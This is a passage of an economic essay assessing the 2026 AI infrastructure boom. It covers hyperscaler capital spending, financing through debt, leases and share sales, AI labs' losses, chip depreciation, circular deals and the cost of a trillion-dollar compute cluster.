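Rangan and Covello argued opposite cases from the same example, a Sun Microsystems server that cost $64,000 in 1997. Rangan noted that within three years cheap chips and free software could do the same work for a fiftieth of the price. Covello answered that the internet needed far fewer of those servers than AI needs chips. Rangan also thought it too early to worry about the lack of applications, since every computing cycle builds infrastructure first, then platforms, then applications.

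Covello doubted that customers would profit even from AI that worked. If one company saves money with AI, its rivals can too, and competition then forces them all to cut prices. This is a good argument about customers' profits, but it doesn't show that AI companies will go unpaid. If every firm in an industry has to buy AI to keep up, AI companies still collect revenue, even though none of those firms gains an advantage. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast with Covello and Nathan, George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, said that a firm that doesn't invest faces a "permanent margin disadvantage".

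Rangan was reassured that established companies with cheap capital and huge customer bases were leading the build-out, whereas weakly financed newcomers had led the one in the late 1990s. He added that the established companies' finance chiefs would slow spending if returns disappointed. Sheridan argued that spending should be compared with revenue. Cloud companies were spending a little over 30% of their cloud revenue on capex, and he thought the technology industry's overall level was in line with earlier investment cycles.

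Sheridan didn't think slow returns would end the boom. He said most bubbles ended because the cost of capital changed dramatically or demand weakened. In the first internet boom, the market peaked in 2000 and returns on capital turned positive only around 2010. That precedent is less reassuring for AI because chips, unlike fiber-optic cable, can't be left unused for ten years until customers need them.

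### Two years later

The skeptics were wrong about what AI could do. Covello said AI wasn't designed to solve complex problems and often produced nonsense even when summarizing text. Acemoglu found it hard to imagine a language model posing questions, developing solutions and testing them. He also doubted that time savings on simple programming would carry over to harder work. Models now summarize long documents routinely and solve research problems in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues note that models can also complete longer and longer software tasks. This doesn't contradict Acemoglu's point that much work in transport, manufacturing and mining is physical.

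Rangan was right that costs would fall, but much of the decline came from better algorithms. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, the sixfold cost gap in Covello's example would close in about twenty months even if Nvidia never cut its prices. Nvidia has kept its pricing power, as Covello suspected it might, with a gross margin of about 75%.

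Both sides expected more restraint from the companies doing the spending. Covello said in 2026 that he had expected hyperscalers to cut capex if their shares lagged the market for long. The shares did lag, but the companies raised capex. He had been partly right in the 2024 interview, though, when he also said that spending would continue as long as corporate profits held up. The companies haven't shown the restraint that Rangan described either.

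Sheridan's ratio no longer holds now that capex has risen. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the 2026 capex of the four hyperscalers and Oracle at over $800 billion. For that to be 30% of cloud revenue, the five companies would need about $2.7 trillion in cloud revenue, and Amazon's cloud business, the largest, brings in $184 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because Meta builds mostly for its own use and some of Amazon's capex goes into warehouses, but these factors are far too small to explain the gap. This spending also exceeds the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time, which weakens Rangan's argument about rich incumbents.

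Covello had guessed that investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses didn't become more apparent in "the next 12-18 months", which meant by December 2025 at the latest. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, only just met that deadline, since Lee dates their real takeoff to the end of 2025.

In the June 2026 podcast, Covello praised the technology's progress and called consumer adoption "magnificent", saying it had far exceeded his expectations. But he was at least as skeptical about the economics as before, and said returns had moved further away. Most consumers use free versions, so businesses have to supply most of the money, and he said, without giving figures, that in many ways businesses were losing more on AI than two years earlier. He said nearly all the profit had gone to chip companies at their customers' expense, which he had never seen in 16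 years of covering the industry.

Lee is far more optimistic about AI, but he agreed that recouping the investment would be hard. He expects total spending of $7 trillion to $8 trillion, and he thinks AI companies would have to create new kinds of business to recover it, because taking over existing sources of profit such as advertising wouldn't be enough.

Covello now thinks everything depends on whether businesses make or save money by using AI. He thinks there may be a problem if people are still saying in two years that it is early. Nathan reminded him that he had set a similar deadline two years earlier.

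### Returns for the customers

In March 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker analyzed what large US companies had told investors about AI in their latest earnings calls. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, 70% of S&P 500 management teams discussed AI, but only 10% put a number on its effect for a specific use and 1% on its effect on earnings. Where managers measured productivity on particular tasks, the median gain was around 30%, with gains mainly in customer support and software development. But Walker found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy.

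The 30% probably overstates the typical result, because companies with disappointing numbers have little reason to publish them. It also measures productivity on a task, and a company can speed up a task without earning more. The economy-wide result is weak evidence against large gains, because fewer than 20% of US establishments were using AI for any business function, and even large gains at some of them would be hard to see in the total.

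Brook Dane, a portfolio manager at Goldman Sachs's asset-management arm, said in 2024 that if AI ended up "just doing coding and customer service, we're massively overspending". Those are the two uses where Walker found gains. Coding, however, has since become a very large market.

Skeptics often cite MIT research in which 95% of organizations reported no return on their AI pilots. Lichtenberg repeats the figure in his article on Covello. A pilot is a limited trial, so the figure is mainly evidence that companies struggle to turn trials into systems that make money. A firm whose pilots all failed could still benefit from the coding tools its engineers use every day. The research also dates from 2025, before the takeoff in coding agents that Lee described.

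Researchers still disagree about how much AI's effect shows up in national productivity statistics. Carollo and colleagues find that the effect has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in US productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the opposite view, that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which productivity stagnates or dips before it climbs. Aschenbrenner described a similar delay in a footnote.

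Small effects so far are compatible with both of the report's forecasts. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.53% over a decade is about 0.05% a year, too little to detect in national data. Briggs expected adoption to stay too low over the next few years to produce large gains.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, also sees only "debatable and not large" signs of higher productivity. His main estimates measure the demand created by building data centers, not productivity. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate the effect of data-center investment above its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. The extra investment raised GDP by only about 0.3% in the simulation, because he assumes that 75% of it is imported. Adding the stock market boom brings the effect to 0.6%.

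Neither figure includes any benefit from using AI, so they don't measure customers' returns. But they are relevant to Covello's warning that companies would cut back on AI in a weaker economy. Half of the boost in Furman's simulation comes from share prices, which depend partly on investors' confidence in AI. If the building boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, his model implies about half a percentage point less growth in the following year and a quarter point less the year after, which would not be a recession.

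## How the 2026 build-out is being financed

The builders have to pay for chips and buildings before they know how much customers will earn from AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their full-year forecasts total $720–740 billion.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 made in January | Forecast made in October |
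|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeds supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

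Aschenbrenner's table put worldwide AI investment at $500 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. These four companies alone will spend $730 billion in 2026, nearly 50% more than his figure for that year. If investment doubles every year, it takes about six and a half months to grow from $500 billion to $730 billion, so spending is roughly half a year ahead of his forecast.

Some of the money isn't for AI. About $28 billion of Amazon's third-quarter capex fell outside its cloud business, and if that share held all year, removing it would bring the four companies' total down to about $650 billion. Part of the remaining cloud spending is for ordinary computing. But the total also leaves out Oracle, SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies and specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave. On balance, Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 was almost certainly too low. His later figures are harder to reach, because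 spending doubles every year in his table, while going from $730 billion to $1 trillion in 2027 would be growth of 37%.

### Where the money comes from

The hyperscalers have paid for most of their building so far with their own cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, and in the third quarter Alphabet and Meta also spent more than they brought in.

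Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2025 that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028, with hyperscalers' own cash covering $1.4 trillion (reproduced in International Monetary Fund [IMF], 2026). Much of the rest would come from outside lenders. Private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks, would supply $800 billion, and ordinary corporate bonds only $200 billion. The IMF warned in April that the totals could be much higher because the hyperscalers had since raised their plans.

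Companies are already relying more on bonds than Morgan Stanley's estimate implied. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of them in the third quarter of 2026, a seventh of what the bank expected all companies to sell over several years.

Leases let a company use a data center without paying for it up front. As of October 2026, Meta had committed to invest 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and to rent them once they open in 2028 and 2029. Meta's share is about $8 billion, which leaves about $33 billion for other investors to provide. Such arrangements keep most of the construction cost out of a company's reported capex and much of the related debt off its balance sheet. Alphabet has signed $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that have yet to begin, according to its October filing, which Rijo (2026) analyzed in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

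Suppliers also invest in their own customers. Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns, accounts for $16.8 billion of the customer orders listed in the same filing, so Google is helping fund a company that has promised to buy from it. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar backing for other companies' data centers and power equipment. If a tenant stops paying rent on one of those data centers, Alphabet may have to pay instead.

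Finally, companies sell shares. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on November 19, 2026, by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

### Alphabet's third quarter

Alphabet was very profitable in its latest quarter but spent more cash than it generated. Huamani (2026) reports in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* that its cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion. Operating income for the whole company rose 30% to $40.6 billion. Its operations generated $42.3 billion of cash, 13% less than a year earlier, but it spent $51.4 billion on capex. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that free cash flow was therefore minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row.

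The drop in operating cash came largely from working capital, meaning items such as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and unsold inventory. These absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Part of the money went into inventory, which has grown since Alphabet began selling complete systems built around its own AI chips. Without this outflow, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8.4 billion.

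The negative figure makes Alphabet's position look somewhat worse than it is, but the fourth quarter will probably be tighter. Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion on capex that quarter to meet its forecast for the year. Even if working capital had not absorbed any cash, operations in the third quarter would have generated only about $60 billion.

Alphabet raised $41.1 billion against a shortfall of $9.1 billion, through the bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares. It bought back no shares. The results sent the stock down almost 13% in a day, which Chittum calls the worst trading day in the company's history. Slower growth in search advertising contributed to the fall, so it can't be attributed to AI spending alone.

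### The labs' losses

OpenAI and Anthropic have no search business to draw on. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, when its revenue was $10 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay and isn't the same as the cash OpenAI used, as 金融界 notes in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

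OpenAI can cover losses like these by selling a small stake in itself, as long as investors value it highly. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock-market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four quarters of losses at the third-quarter rate would come to about $44 billion, which it could raise at that valuation by selling roughly 3.5% of the company. At a quarter of that valuation, it would have to sell about 14% and would probably struggle to find buyers.

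Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. It lost $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of its revenue. But the $70.7 billion in computing commitments due in the twelve months after September would use up most of the $81 billion from the share sale if customers' payments covered none of them.

### How long do chips last?

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He estimated that this would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they stay useful that long. It said its A100s, released in 2020, were still in heavy use.

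Alphabet depreciates most of its servers and networking equipment over six years and its data centers over seven to 40. Servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure, so on capex of $200 billion they would cost about $130 billion, or $22 billion a year in depreciation over six years. If they lasted only three years, depreciation would be $43 billion a year. The difference, for one year's purchases alone, is about 13% of Alphabet's operating income at the current rate.

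Assuming a longer life for equipment, however, only moves its cost to later years. If a company bought the same amount of equipment every year, its yearly depreciation would eventually equal its yearly purchases whether it assumed a life of three years or six. The assumption matters so much now because purchases are growing fast. If spending doubles every year, a company that assumes six years records depreciation equal to about 33% of the latest year's purchases, while a company that assumes three years records 58%.

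The IMF tested the same assumption on ten hyperscalers, whose property and equipment had an average implied life of about seven years. Cutting that to three years would reduce their operating profit margin by more than nine percentage points. The test is harsh because it gives buildings the same three-year life as chips, but the IMF used balance sheets from before most of the 2026 spending.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) treats chips as worthless after three years because newer designs make them obsolete. That seems too pessimistic while the shortage lasts, but Burry's charge that companies depreciate their chips too slowly could still prove right once supply catches up. Depreciation rules don't change how much cash a company has already spent, but if its chips wear out or lose their value in three years, it has to buy replacements twice as often as its accounts assume.

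### Does circular money inflate demand?

When a supplier invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on that supplier's computing, the supplier is funding part of its own reported revenue. The IMF warned that more financing of this kind could raise valuations and hide how much real demand there is. Suppliers reply that they can't keep up with orders.

The labs' dependence on investors' money is a better test of circular financing than the deals themselves. Anthropic's customers covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter, so most of the money it spent on computing came from outside the circle, even though Amazon and Alphabet are shareholders. Some of those customers, however, are startups that are also spending investors' money. OpenAI's customers covered slightly less than half of its adjusted operating costs, so the objection that the financing is circular is much stronger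 for its purchases than for Anthropic's.

Circular deals also spread losses. If a lab's value falls, suppliers that own part of it lose on their shares just as the lab becomes a worse customer. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, after gaining $10.9 billion a year earlier, although these holdings aren't all in AI companies.

### Do backlogs prove demand?

Alphabet's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay in future, was $567.7 billion at the end of September, up from $155 billion for Google Cloud a year earlier (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*). Alphabet's backlog now equals more than four and a half years of cloud revenue at the current rate.

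A backlog is better evidence than a forecast because it consists of signed contracts that customers can't freely cancel. But suppliers will collect the money only if their customers can pay, and a few labs account for a large part of the industry's orders. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 total $451.6 billion, equal to about 80% of Alphabet's whole backlog, though Anthropic owes the money to several suppliers. Much of the backlog therefore depends on the same future AI revenue that is at issue in Cahn's formula.

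If one lab failed during a shortage, its suppliers could rent the capacity to someone else. A failure caused by a general drop in demand for AI would be far more costly, because other customers would be cutting back too. Alphabet might then also have to honor some of its guarantees for other companies' data centers. Alphabet itself has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, much more than its backlog, although it will use some of those purchases for search, YouTube and its other businesses.

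### Is the debt dangerous?

The hyperscalers look safe. In April the IMF put the debt of the ten companies it studied at about $800 billion, and Alphabet alone earns operating income at an annual rate of $162 billion. In the IMF's three-year scenario, where the companies borrow to replace their equipment sooner, their debt rises to over $1 trillion and the cost of insuring it against default rises by about 0.6 percentage points. That would be a large increase, since the insurance cost between 0.2 and 1.6 points at the time, depending on the company. The IMF still regarded obsolete chips mainly as a business risk for the companies, not an immediate threat to financial stability.

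Weaker companies are also borrowing. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave's operating margin had fallen from 20% to 4% in a year, and that skeptical analysts thought its commitments were out of proportion to its revenue and cash flow. The IMF warned that if AI spending fell sharply while credit tightened, data-center lenders could have trouble when loans came due for refinancing, and the strain could reach banks through their links with private credit funds. Some of those funds were already under pressure for other reasons. The New Arab reported that Blackstone, KKR, Apollo and other managers had limited withdrawals, although the IMF thought the effects would probably stay contained.

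Because the hyperscalers are profitable, a wave of defaults among them is unlikely, but their profits don't protect shareholders, the labs or the lenders behind smaller builders. The industry has also become more exposed to a sharp change in the cost of capital, which Sheridan named as one of the triggers for the end of a bubble. A rise in interest rates affects a company that has to sell bonds every quarter sooner than one that builds entirely from its own cash.

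### What a $1 trillion cluster would take

The four hyperscalers would spend $1 trillion in about 16 months at the midpoint of their 2026 spending forecasts. Putting all of it into one cluster would leave nothing for their other data centers.

Owning a $1 trillion cluster would cost far more each year than running it. Five-year depreciation would be $200 billion a year. Using Alphabet's asset lives, and 20 years for the buildings, it would be about $126 billion. Patel and Dean assume that chips make up 70% of the cost and last three years, which gives around $250 billion. They also estimate that $2 trillion would buy roughly 66 GW of capacity in 2030, so $1 trillion would buy about 33 GW. Electricity for that at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $17 billion a year. If the owner borrowed the full amount at 5%, interest would initially add $50 billion a year. With five-year depreciation,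 the initial total would be about $267 billion a year.

Depreciation and power alone come to $217 billion, so at Cahn's 50% gross margin the cluster would need revenue of about $430 billion a year. That is more than three times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Aschenbrenner expected a cluster costing a little over $1 trillion to have 100 GW of power, and 33 GW is a third of that. His estimate of computing power holds up better. At the projected price of Colossus 2, $1 trillion buys the equivalent of 31 million H100s. If computing per dollar improves by 35% a year, as he assumed, the same money would buy about 100 million by 2030, the number in his table.

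No single company can pay for a trillion-dollar cluster from its present business. Amazon, the biggest spender, would need to commit its entire capex for four and a half years, and the yearly cost of about $267 billion is well above Alphabet's operating income. A company would need several times the AI revenue that any lab has now, or lenders confident that such revenue was coming.

A consortium could manage the construction cost more easily. The cluster would cost $333 billion a year over three years, a third of what Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend in 2027. Outside investors could provide much of the money, as they are doing for Meta's data centers. But the members compete to sell AI, and they would have to agree on who could use the cluster and for what. They would still need the $430 billion of revenue.

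$333 billion a year is about 1% of US GDP, roughly two and a half times the share spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. The US government could borrow that much, and might do so for the national security reasons Aschenbrenner had in mind. Guaranteeing a consortium's debt would cost the government less at first, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the revenue didn't arrive.
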